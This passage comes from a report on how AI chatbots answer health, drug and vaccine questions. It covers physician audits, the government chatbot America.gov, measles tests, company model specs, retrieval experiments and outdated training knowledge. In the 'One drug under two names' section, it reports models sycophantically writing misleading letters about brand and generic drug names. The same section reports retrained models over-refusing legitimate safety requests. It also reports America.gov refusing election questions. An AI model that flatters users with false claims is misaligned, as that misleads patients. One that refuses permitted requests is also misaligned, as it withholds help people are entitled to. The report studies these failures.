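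Parents often ask less precise questions, and the best evidence on those comes from *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025). Its overall rates of problematic and unsafe replies were given earlier, in the comparison with the vaccine audits. In late 2024, the team asked four public chatbots 222 questions, worded exactly as a patient might type them. Licensed physicians then rated the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

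The paper breaks its results down by chatbot and type of fault, not by subject, so it gives no separate rate for medicines, but some of its questions relate to them. "How do I get rid of my child's phlegm cough?" was one of only nine questions to which all four chatbots gave problematic replies. In reply to a similar question about mucus in a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water, soup and herbal tea, which are unsafe for young babies, without first asking the child's age.

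The chatbots' most common fault was not asking for facts that the answer depended on, which also happened with the catch-up vaccine schedule in the Philadelphia test. For a medicine, the missing fact may be a child's age or weight, a pregnancy, or another drug the person is taking.

One reply closely resembles the invented example of the cold remedy. A mother asked whether she could breastfeed after surgery, and Llama replied that most painkillers are safe, "but some may affect milk supply or baby's behavior". The physician who rated the reply objected that opioids, a group of strong painkillers, can slow a baby's breathing. The word "behavior" greatly understates that risk, and a mother who read it might not recognise a drowsy baby as an emergency. Only one physician rated the replies to each question, so another might have passed some of those that failed.

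*Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* tested the three chatbots on drug questions from Thailand. ChatGPT answered every question on general product facts and side effects correctly, but all three chatbots did poorly on children's medicines and on dietary and herbal supplements. Each category had only four questions, which is enough to suggest a weakness but too few to measure it.

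Questions about these medicines are also harder to answer when the person already has an illness. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* describes a test by Sheikh and colleagues, who asked two versions of ChatGPT whether non-prescription medicines and supplements are safe for people with kidney disease. ChatGPT-4's answers matched those in Micromedex, a commercial drug database, 81.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT-3.5. Both models often answered "unknown toxicity" for supplements.

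Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, found that general texts mention a drug's contraindications much less often than its uses. They sampled three approved uses and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs, then searched the drug's Wikipedia article and 40 research abstracts for them. Those texts mentioned 29% of the uses and 16% of the contraindications, whereas FDA labels covered both about equally.

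Language models had a similar gap. Accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points on uses but only 5 on contraindications from the smallest to the largest of five Qwen2.5 models. When the FDA label contained the relevant fact, supplying it raised accuracy on contraindications by 15.8 points. The largest of these models is small by current standards, so the gap may be a different size in popular chatbots.

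### One drug under two names

Unlike the tests above, which used sincere questions, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025; not the VaxEval team) gave models an instruction that made no sense in *When helpfulness backfires*. Using the brand and generic names of 50 drugs, they told the model to write a persuasive letter about each drug, warning that the product under one name had new side effects and urging people to take it under the other. Both names refer to the same drug, as Tylenol and acetaminophen do, so the letter could only mislead.

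The team's earlier work had shown that the models could match the names correctly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter in all 50 cases, Llama 3 8B in 47 and Llama 3 70B in 29. The paper describes this as sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth.

Two additions to the prompt helped. One told the model it could refuse, and the other told it to first recall how the brand and generic names were related. With permission to refuse alone, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32, while the Llama models barely changed. Using both additions worked far better than giving permission alone.

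| Model | Refusals, original prompt | Refusals, both additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 of 50 | At least 33 of 50, mostly without the correct reason |

A patient who doesn't know that the two names mean the same drug is unlikely to add such hints. The team therefore also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B further on 300 examples of good refusals. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on cancer drugs not among the examples rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama's rose from 30% to 99%. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed.

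The researchers play down a drawback of the extra training. They gave the retrained models 20 legitimate requests, half of them based on real FDA safety recalls. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. The training therefore replaced one departure from official guidance with another, because the models refused a quarter or more of legitimate safety requests.

Writing a letter on instruction also differs from answering a question, so the 100% figure does not mean that these models would tell a patient that Tylenol and acetaminophen are different drugs. The risk comes from requests that already assume they are different, such as the paper's example, "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol". A pregnant woman could easily have typed something like it after Trump's warning in September 2025, which named the brand.

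The newest models tested in the experiment were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Later research on sycophancy suggests that the problem has mostly changed form rather than disappeared. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites work by Christophe and colleagues in which larger models were better at resisting users' false medical beliefs, but models that reason step by step sometimes used that reasoning to justify those beliefs.

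## Public chatbots after official advice changed, and their makers' rules

Official US vaccine advice changed faster than researchers could publish audits, so most studies described so far compared chatbots' answers with older guidance. Evidence from after the changes comes mainly from small tests that journalists and university staff ran in autumn 2026. The testers questioned ChatGPT and America.gov, a federal government chatbot.

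### A chatbot limited to official sources

President Trump launched the government chatbot America.gov on 29 September 2026. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). At launch it could only give information, but the government plans to let people submit applications and renewals through it from 2027. Its developers built it with Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok, according to *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026).

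The US government promises that its AI chatbot, America.gov, gives "simple answers only from official government sources". Céline Gounder, an infectious-disease specialist and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, published the day after the launch, she reported that it got some right and some wrong. She also pointed out that its health answers cite agencies that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. runs as health secretary.

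The site promises concordance, but a doctor also checks answers against the evidence, so an answer can keep the promise and still fail the doctor's check. These invented examples show that wrong answers from such a chatbot can have quite different causes.

| Cause | Example of a reply | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The official page gives a misleading picture of the evidence | "Studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism." | The CDC, by correcting its page |
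| The official page is no longer in force | "Flu vaccination is for you and your doctor to decide," from the schedule that a court suspended in March 2026 | The site's operators, by removing or marking old pages |
| The reply departs from a correct page | "Babies no longer need hepatitis B vaccine at birth." | The site's operators, by changing the model, its instructions or the search |

A more capable model might make fewer mistakes of the last kind, but it would not prevent errors caused by a misleading page, and might repeat the page more faithfully. Experiments that restrict a model's sources can separate these causes.

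Limiting a chatbot to official sources also leaves open which official source it should use. If a parent asked America.gov in October 2026 which vaccines a baby needs, government websites could offer the schedule the court had restored, the January revision it had suspended, and the recommendations Trump had announced in August. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that the administration was working to carry out the August order. Trump had publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, although Kennedy's closed-door research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

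Acetaminophen in pregnancy raises the same problem, because Trump's remarks and the FDA's letter both came from the government. A sensible rule would be to follow the latest advice in force from the body with legal authority over the question. The FDA letter would then outrank a presidential speech, and the restored schedule would outrank the suspended one. A program that ranks passages only by how closely they match the question would not apply this rule.

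A chatbot on a government website can also disagree with the government's advice. Officials added Grok to realfood.gov, the website for the new American food pyramid. STAT News' *We tested the government's official new AI nutrition tool* reports that when someone asked how trustworthy the pyramid is, Grok gave a mixed answer that partly criticized it.

### Answers that changed within a day

The clearest reports of changing answers on America.gov concern elections. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports two answers to a question about widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. On launch day, the chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. A day later, it replied to the same question that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections".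 That day it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Joe Biden had been the worst ever.

Legum calls the change censorship, but AFP reported that it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted the chatbot. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) collected answers from several colleagues at the news outlet Axios, and the pattern is less clear than in AFP's before-and-after comparison.

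| When | Who asked about the 2020 election | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Axios | Biden won |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Lotz | Refused |
| 30 September | An editor in New Jersey | Refused |
| 30 September | A colleague in Arkansas | Biden won |
| 30 September, afternoon | Lotz | Biden won |

Lotz got an answer again in the afternoon, which a permanent block would not explain. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, offered some innocent explanations. The question may be so close to the line between fact and politics that the model answers or refuses by chance. Gemini and Grok may also treat it differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, accepted that chance could be responsible but warned that the chatbot's rules might also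 be steering answers towards what the president wants. Someone could also have tightened the instructions overnight and loosened them later.

These reports show that people got different answers, but not why. The General Services Administration, a federal agency, did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's rules.

The same thing could happen with health questions, because vaccine advice has become a political subject. "How much Tylenol can I take?" is plainly a request for official information, but "Was Trump right about Tylenol?" might trigger the rule against political commentary. A pregnant woman could have a practical reason to ask the second question, and a refusal would give her neither the FDA's advice nor the evidence.

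### ChatGPT on the measles vaccine

Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases in 2026 by early October, the most of any state. Staff at a behavioral economics center at the University of Pennsylvania asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine, sometimes as a reluctant parent might. Ross published their findings on 14 October.

ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination. It gave the CDC's ages for the two doses (12 to 15 months, then four to six years) and put their effectiveness at 97%. It listed pneumonia, brain inflammation and death among the possible complications of measles. It explained what each ingredient in the vaccine does and described the ingredients as safe. They are safe for nearly all children, but not for the few with a severe allergy to one of them.

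Most of these answers cannot show how ChatGPT responds to a change in official advice, because the advice on measles vaccine had not changed. Even the suspended January schedule recommended the vaccine for every child. The answer about autism is more informative, because the CDC had rewritten its page on the subject about 11 months earlier and its new wording moved away from the evidence. ChatGPT nonetheless replied that the best available evidence shows that the vaccine does not cause autism.

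The staff then tried to get help with avoiding the vaccine.

- They asked what to tell a doctor to support a decision not to vaccinate. ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history, and offered to prepare questions for the doctor or go through the evidence on particular worries.
- They asked for key papers showing the vaccine's health risks. ChatGPT promised to separate papers on real side effects from those that later research had contradicted or journals had retracted, but then listed none.
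- They asked for a nearby doctor who would let them leave the child unvaccinated. ChatGPT found a practice in Philadelphia that accepts unvaccinated children, and noted that this didn't mean its doctors would sign an exemption.

The missing list of papers is a fault, because the vaccine has documented side effects, including fever and, rarely, seizures brought on by fever, and a parent who asks about them should get real references. A parent who already suspects a cover-up may take the omission as confirmation.

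ChatGPT answered much more fully when the staff asked for help persuading a skeptical relative to vaccinate. It gave five strategies from behavioral science. One was to compare how the relative would feel after a child's sore arm and after a serious case of measles. Another was to point out that "Doing nothing isn't choosing zero risk".

A chatbot has good reason to help one side more than the other on measles vaccination, because the evidence and nearly every health authority support it. Doing the same would be harder to defend for COVID-19 vaccination of a healthy four-year-old, where American bodies give conflicting advice. A chatbot that argued for one answer there would side with some authorities over others, possibly without telling the parent that they disagree.

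### What a test by one person cannot establish

One test can prove that a chatbot can give a certain answer, but not how often it does. Gounder's 37 questions, like the small vaccine audits, give only a rough error rate, and a journalist will naturally choose questions that test a weak point.

Repeating a question is the usual way to account for chance variation, but because America.gov stores answers, someone who asked the same question ten times in an hour might get one stored reply ten times and conclude that the chatbot was perfectly consistent. The repeats would have to be more than two hours apart. They should also come from several places and use several wordings, since rephrasing the election question sometimes changed the response.

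Neither health test could measure the effect of a change in official advice. America.gov did not exist before September 2026, and Ross reports no earlier round of questions to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's answer about autism might have been the same in 2024. To detect an effect, researchers would have to ask the same questions before and after a change, including some on which the advice had stayed the same, and save every reply with its sources. If answers to both kinds of question changed in similar ways, a model update would be a better explanation than the new advice.

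Results for one service also may not apply to another. America.gov uses Gemini and Grok, but its instructions and sources differ from those of the public chatbots. The realfood.gov test is similarly weak evidence of how Grok answers elsewhere.

### What the makers' rules require

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. The company also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement for cases that instructions do not cover.

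Those values conflict when a parent asks for arguments against the measles vaccine. The parent's intent is clear and the decision is largely theirs, but a one-sided list could harm the child and would be misleading if it left out the evidence. ChatGPT's offer to prepare questions for the doctor is a reasonable compromise. However, the Pennsylvania test came out two weeks before the revision, so it can only reflect earlier rules.

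The earlier rules, in the 2025 editions of the Model Spec, were more specific about disputed facts. Models were to make clear how much support each view had, to avoid false balance. On medical questions, they were to give useful information without trying to replace professional advice, and to keep any disclaimer short.

Anthropic published a version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It wants Claude to be balanced where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and to state clear evidence plainly even if some people won't welcome it. It also considers needless caveats a failure. Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions. Claude can do both by admitting the limits that matter, such as not having examined a child the user asks about, and otherwise answering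 directly.

Companies also set rules for customers in their usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits using its services to provide tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, a business that uses Claude to give consumers medical guidance must have a qualified professional review the output and must disclose that it uses AI. These policies affect what a clinic or app developer may build, but don't determine how a chatbot should answer a question about a vaccine schedule.

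Under both companies' rules, a model should be guided by the strength of the evidence on matters of fact. None of these provisions requires it to follow a national health authority. The model must therefore judge how strong the evidence is, and whether a government page that has changed is still a reliable guide to that evidence.

Published rules also don't fully describe any one service, because an organisation that builds a chatbot on someone else's model adds its own instructions. America.gov's chatbot told Lotz that it could not share its internal instructions. Users can read OpenAI's and Anthropic's general rules, but not how America.gov's operators have instructed their chatbot to handle vaccine questions.

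### Kennedy's claim and the replies

On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy spoke at a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement. He said AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them check their doctors' advice, according to Perrone (2026) in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*. He also said public officials would never again be able to dominate people by telling them to trust the experts.

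His practical argument was that a patient may have a thousand pages of medical records and six minutes with a doctor, who cannot read them all. He said that AI can, and that its second opinion is "much better informed than any doctor in the country". *Whopper of the Week* (2026), by Defend Public Health, a group that campaigns against his policies, quotes these remarks at length and objects that information is only one part of care.

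Kennedy has a stronger case on medical records than his critics allow, because AI handles long documents well. But few people give a chatbot a thousand pages. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports on research in which researchers gave several chatbots only a few facts, such as a patient's age, sex and main complaint. The chatbots tended to settle on a diagnosis too soon and were wrong 80% of the time, but they did well once they had fuller information. A chatbot may therefore give a better second opinion to a patient who supplies a complete record than to one who types a single sentence.

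Doctors objected strongly to the comparison. Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, notes that the consultancy McKinsey claimed the same week that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show that AI is better informed than every doctor.

Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, objected for a different reason. He told Perrone that AI combines the medical literature and case studies, so it gives people medical expertise. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but he expects it to strengthen medical professionals' recommendations more often than Kennedy's contrarian views.

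The Pennsylvania test and the audits in which chatbots rejected vaccine myths support Emanuel and Wachter. But Emanuel's description is too simple, because training data also includes forums and advertisements, and a company's instructions can limit which sources a chatbot uses, as with America.gov. Kennedy said AI would free people from the advice of public officials, but that is the advice America.gov gives its users.

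Kennedy also suggested that if somebody tells you a vaccine will prevent infection and transmission, or that you should have it to protect your grandmother, AI may reply that the vaccine doesn't do that. Whether that reply is right depends on the vaccine. Two doses of measles vaccine prevent most infections, so vaccinated people rarely pass the virus on. COVID-19 vaccines protect better against severe illness than against infection, and their protection against infection fades within months. The British vaccine committee counts protecting grandparents among the benefits of vaccinating children against pneumococcus. A chatbot that gave the answer Kennedy described for all vaccines would be overgeneralising, which was the most common error in VaxEval.

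Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for his department, later described his aim more modestly. She told Perrone that he wants people to use AI to understand their health data, compare it with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors.

Some objections were about money. Glenn Cohen, a bioethics expert at Harvard Law School, was surprised that someone so suspicious of food companies had not seen that AI companies' incentives may also diverge from the public good. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors, which paid up to $300,000 each. Robert Malone, who served on the federal vaccine committee under Kennedy, called the event "classic pay-to-play". These incentives and sponsorships weaken the idea that a patient who turns from a doctor to a chatbot escapes outside interests, though they don't make a chatbot's answer about measles wrong.

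### Should a chatbot follow the authority or the evidence?

Emanuel expects good AI to follow the medical literature, while America.gov's stated rule is to follow the government. A chatbot could also report both views and make clear who holds each. These invented replies show how a chatbot following each rule might answer an American parent who asks, "Do vaccines cause autism?"

| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
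| Follow the national authority | "According to the CDC, studies have not ruled out a link with infant vaccines." |
| Follow the evidence | "No. Large studies have found no link, and the evidence is strongest for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine." |
| Report both | "Research has found no link. The CDC's website now states that studies have not ruled one out for infant vaccines, but the World Health Organization's vaccine safety committee has reviewed the evidence and found no causal link." |

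There is a serious case for following the national authority. It knows how common a disease is in the country, how well hospitals test mothers for infections, and what the health service can afford. It is also accountable in ways that a chatbot isn't, since medical societies could challenge the January schedule in court, but there is no comparable procedure for challenging a chatbot's advice on the rotavirus vaccine. A single source of advice also spares parents from comparing rival schedules. According to KFF, vaccinologists warn that differing state and federal guidance could leave parents unsure which to follow and undermine trust in vaccines.

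None of these advantages helps much with the autism question. Local knowledge is irrelevant because whether a vaccine causes autism does not depend on where a child lives. A chatbot that followed each national authority would still give parents in New York and London different answers. The CDC's new wording also did not come from the usual expert process. Agency officials said political appointees had made the change without input from the relevant staff, according to CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*.

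Americans may also disagree about which authority to follow, as they did when many states declined to follow the January schedule in full. In a KFF poll that month, fewer than half of adults were confident in federal health agencies' recommendations on childhood vaccines. Low confidence weakens the argument that advice from a single official source will settle parents' doubts, though it doesn't make the advice wrong.

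The evidence rule gives the best short answer about autism. But it requires the chatbot to judge the evidence, and the tests in earlier sections found chatbots that invented references and confidently gave wrong intervals between doses. A chatbot allowed to overrule incorrect official pages may also overrule correct ones. The risk is greater when the research is mixed. On acetaminophen in pregnancy, a chatbot could cite the review by Prada and colleagues for caution or the Swedish sibling study for reassurance, and present either one as "the evidence".

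A parent who gets a plain "no" and later finds the CDC's page may conclude that the chatbot was wrong or was hiding something. The longer reply, which reports both views, prepares the parent for the page and explains why it doesn't change the answer. Reporting both views can create false balance, though. A reply that said only "The CDC says one thing and the World Health Organization says another" would leave the parent to choose between two famous institutions without knowing the evidence. The reply in the table avoids this by giving the research finding first.

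That makes it the best of the three for this question, although it is the longest. When the question is what a parent should do, the official recommendation should be more prominent. A good reply to a Danish parent's question about rotavirus vaccine would take its facts from the research, attribute the recommendation to the Danish authorities, and mention that neighbouring countries chose differently.

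Even this approach is awkward when several bodies have a say, as with a COVID-19 vaccine for a healthy American child. Many parents would stop reading a reply long enough to cover them all. But a parent who hears only about the CDC schedule may first learn of the FDA's narrower approval when a pharmacist turns the child away.

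## Experiments on retrieval and training data

Researchers can investigate why a chatbot gives an out-of-date answer by repeating the same questions and changing only the text supplied with them. They can also look for patterns in the errors, such as whether wrong answers tend to match older advice or advice from one country.

### Answering from the official text

In July 2026, Feldman and colleagues tested how well models answer questions about UK guidance when given that guidance. The test used PubHealthBench's 7,929 multiple-choice questions and the official documents they are based on.

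They first split the documents at their headings into 5,358 passages. Each passage kept the headings above it, so a paragraph about a second dose would still include the vaccine's name.

An embedding model then converted every passage into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in the best model) that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software converted each question the same way and ranked the passages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

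The team also ranked the passages by the words they share with the question. Keyword ranking is good at exact names such as MenACWY, which a vector may blur together with other meningitis vaccines. To combine the two rankings, the software gave each passage this score:

score = α / (60 + rank by meaning) + (1 − α) / (60 + rank by keywords)

The weight α sets how much a passage's rank by meaning counts relative to its rank by keywords, and 0.75 worked best for the strongest embedding model. Suppose passage A ranks first by meaning but 40th by keywords, while passage B ranks second by meaning and first by keywords. A scores 0.75/61 + 0.25/100 ≈ 0.0148 and B scores 0.75/62 + 0.25/61 ≈ 0.0162, so B moves to the top.

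| Search method | Right passage ranked first | Right passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone (BM25) | 65% | 91% |
| NV-Embed-v2, the best embedding model | 76% | 98% |
| NV-Embed-v2 with keywords | 80% | 99% |
| EmbeddingGemma, a small embedding model | 27% | 69% |
| EmbeddingGemma with keywords | 63% | 93% |

Keyword search was much better than EmbeddingGemma at finding the right page, so a chatbot with retrieval can still be poor at finding it. The right passage also ranked much lower once it exceeded 700 to 800 words, probably because it mixed several topics.

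Finally, the software added the top-ranked passages to the prompt along with the question. Most models did best with three or five passages, because additional passages introduced irrelevant text. Feldman and colleagues compared the results with the best earlier score without retrieval, GPT-4.5's 92.5%. At least three of their 11 models were also tested in the earlier study, which allows a closer comparison.

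| Model | Without passages (2025) | With passages (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 99.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 87% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 97.9% |

When given the right text, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on an ordinary office computer, beat a far larger model that was given no text. Only Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, stayed far behind, at 66.4%.

Faulty questions should have limited even a perfectly informed model to about 97%, but the highest scores are slightly above that. A model that can see the source passage can choose the option whose wording matches it, even when the question is faulty, so part of the gain probably comes from matching text.

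The models made more errors when the team removed the answer options from 760 questions and supplied up to 15 passages. An AI judge rated 88% to 97% of most models' answers complete, but even the best model kept to the relevant passage in only 64% of its answers. Answers that didn't tended to add advice from neighbouring passages. For instance, a parent who asks when the second meningitis B dose is due might also get instructions meant for children with a rare immune disorder. The judge saw only one passage per question, so it also marked down correct additions from other official pages. Still, additions became more common when the right passage ranked lower, which suggests that the models were drawing on the passages that came first.

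A search of the open web, unlike this collection, may find no correct answer at all.

### When the search results are wrong

Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, compared search engines, language models alone, and language models given search results. They used three sets of 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. One set was entirely about COVID-19.

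Between 50% and 70% of the top search results gave the right answer. Most of the others gave no clear answer, and 10% to 15% gave a wrong one. Simulated searchers who took a majority vote among three pages made no better decisions than those who trusted the first page that answered the question, despite reading about three times as many results.

The plain models answered about 80% of the questions correctly. On one set, ChatGPT scored 76% when given only the question and 90% when the prompt also steered it towards expert sources. Few ordinary users would write such a prompt.

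The team then gave five of the models passages from Google's top results. This generally helped on two of the three question sets, and it helped the weakest model most. With the expert prompt, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, rose from 36% to more than 70% on one set. But on the COVID-19 questions, four of the five models did worse with the passages. The models already answered these questions well on their own, so the search results could add little and could still introduce errors. With only 50 questions per set, most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

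In another test, each model received three passages at once. The models almost always answered correctly when all three passages were right, but their accuracy fell sharply when all three were wrong. The wrong passages may not have caused the whole drop, because questions for which Google returns only wrong pages are probably hard anyway. Search may help least with the questions models most often get wrong, since the search engines also did poorly on the few questions that every model got wrong without search results. In the COVID-19 set, only 6% of the top ten results for those questions gave the right answer, compared with 53% for the whole set.

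The question of whether vaccines cause autism was not one of the hard ones. Fernández-Pichel told Finnegan (2025), in *Vaccine information*, that GPT-4 had given "a clear, evidence-based answer" to it. GPT-4 gave that answer before the CDC rewrote its web page on the subject in November 2025. A chatbot that searches the web today may find the new text and could then answer less accurately than the older model did from memory.

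All the models in this comparison are several generations old, and newer ones may be better at rejecting a bad passage.

### Old advice outnumbers new

When a chatbot doesn't search, its answer depends on what its training text contained and how often. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for outdated knowledge using reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. They found 512 questions on which a later review had changed the verdict. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2019 update concluded that they may.

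Eight models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and they gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random choice among the three verdicts would give the outdated one 33% of the time. The models clearly did badly on these questions, but these rates are weak evidence that old reviews caused their errors.

OLMo 2's training text is public, so Vladika and colleagues could count how often the title of each review appears in it. Older reviews appear more often because websites and other papers have had longer to mention them. Yet OLMo 2 gave the smallest share of outdated verdicts of the eight models, so these counts alone don't predict how a model will answer.

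Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They wrote 721 questions about changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. The options were the current answer, the outdated answer, two answers that matched neither version, and "I don't know".

| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Either of the two other wrong answers |
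|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% |

When GPT-5 was wrong, it chose the outdated answer, which had once been official guidance, five times as often as the other two wrong answers combined. If it had picked among the wrong answers at random, it would have chosen the outdated one half as often as the other two combined.

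Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, starting with those published well before the model's training cut-off. They think this is probably because people have written less about recent guidance.

The models were even worse at recalling what earlier versions of a guideline had recommended. When a question named the year of the older guideline, their accuracy was 25% to 54% of what it was for the current one. Including a date in the prompt, as PubHealthBench does, therefore does not guarantee that a model will answer according to the guidance in force on that date.

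Models can also support outdated advice with real studies. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug. The European urology guideline dropped it in 2025 after the drug lost its American approval for urothelial cancer. A model can still recommend it and cite studies that once supported its use, which makes the mistake harder to spot.

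### New text, incomplete answer

Searching did little to correct outdated answers in the same experiments. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two search systems designed for biomedical research. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 percentage points, while the other lowered it by 3.2 points. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point either way. In one failure the team examined, the model found the right guideline but answered incorrectly after a general web search added other documents. Guan and colleagues attribute the error to the conflict between the sources.

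In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed the search step. They collected 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations and gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. An AI judge assessed whether each reply recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important in the new advice.

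| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the new advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the 14 models, left out or altered part of the new advice in more than a fifth of its replies. Some of these omissions were minor, so two clinicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's replies to find out how many mattered. They judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those clinically wrong.

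Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 10.7% of its replies when a recommendation had become stronger, weaker or more certain, but in only 3.0% when the guideline had added a new recommendation. Many of the 2025 and 2026 changes to American vaccine guidance, such as the moves to shared decision-making, altered the strength of an existing recommendation.

Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prefer the new evidence. Replies with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that fully included the new advice barely changed. Trusting the old version too much was apparently not the model's main difficulty.

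### American advice in French

Training data also contains far more text from some countries than from others. In *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this imbalance with 30 invented patients who might need a scan of the brain or spine. For each patient, an American guideline conflicted with one from France, the UK, Canada or a European society.

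When the prompt named no guideline, GPT-o3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. Mistral is a French company and DeepSeek a Chinese one, so the preference does not depend on where the developer is based. Translating the cases into French made little difference, and the models still followed the American guideline in 24 to 26 of them. French is a weak clue to location, though, because people also speak it in Canada, Belgium and Switzerland.

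The researchers next told the models which guideline to follow. With American guidelines, the models got 23 to 26 of the 30 cases right. The table shows how many they got right with the other guidelines, first when given only the guideline's name and then with two kinds of help.

| Model | Name of the guideline only | Name and web search | Name and full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 11 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
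| Mistral Large | 9 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Naming the country's guideline is therefore not enough if the model has learned little of its content. Supplying the text solved most of the problem, and web search solved part of it. The team ran the tests with supplied text or web search on the companies' public websites and the other tests through a direct connection to the models, so the comparison is not exact. But the gains are probably too large for this difference to explain all of them.

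Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute the preference to the dominance of American medical literature in the training data. They didn't train models on different mixtures of text, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one. Chatbots might make the same error with the childhood vaccine schedules of neighbouring countries. A Swiss parent who asks in German about measles vaccine could easily get the ages recommended in Germany, because about ten times as many people write about the German schedule as about the Swiss one.

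The language of a question can also directly affect the quality of the answer. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which answers in other languages were substantially less accurate and consistent than answers in English. The translated questions in VaxEval showed no such gap, but they covered only three of the most widely written languages.

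### Private clinics and drug advertisements

A chatbot that searches the web also finds pages by people who are selling something. In a study published in *Connections Digital Health & AI*, a BMJ journal, Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. They made 540 queries from five cities, including London, Paris and New York, and received 5,025 links, according to SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026).

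Research institutions accounted for about half of the links, for-profit businesses selling treatments for 23.4%, and government and other public institutions for only 3.7%. The chatbots differed greatly.

| Chatbot | Share of its links that led to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
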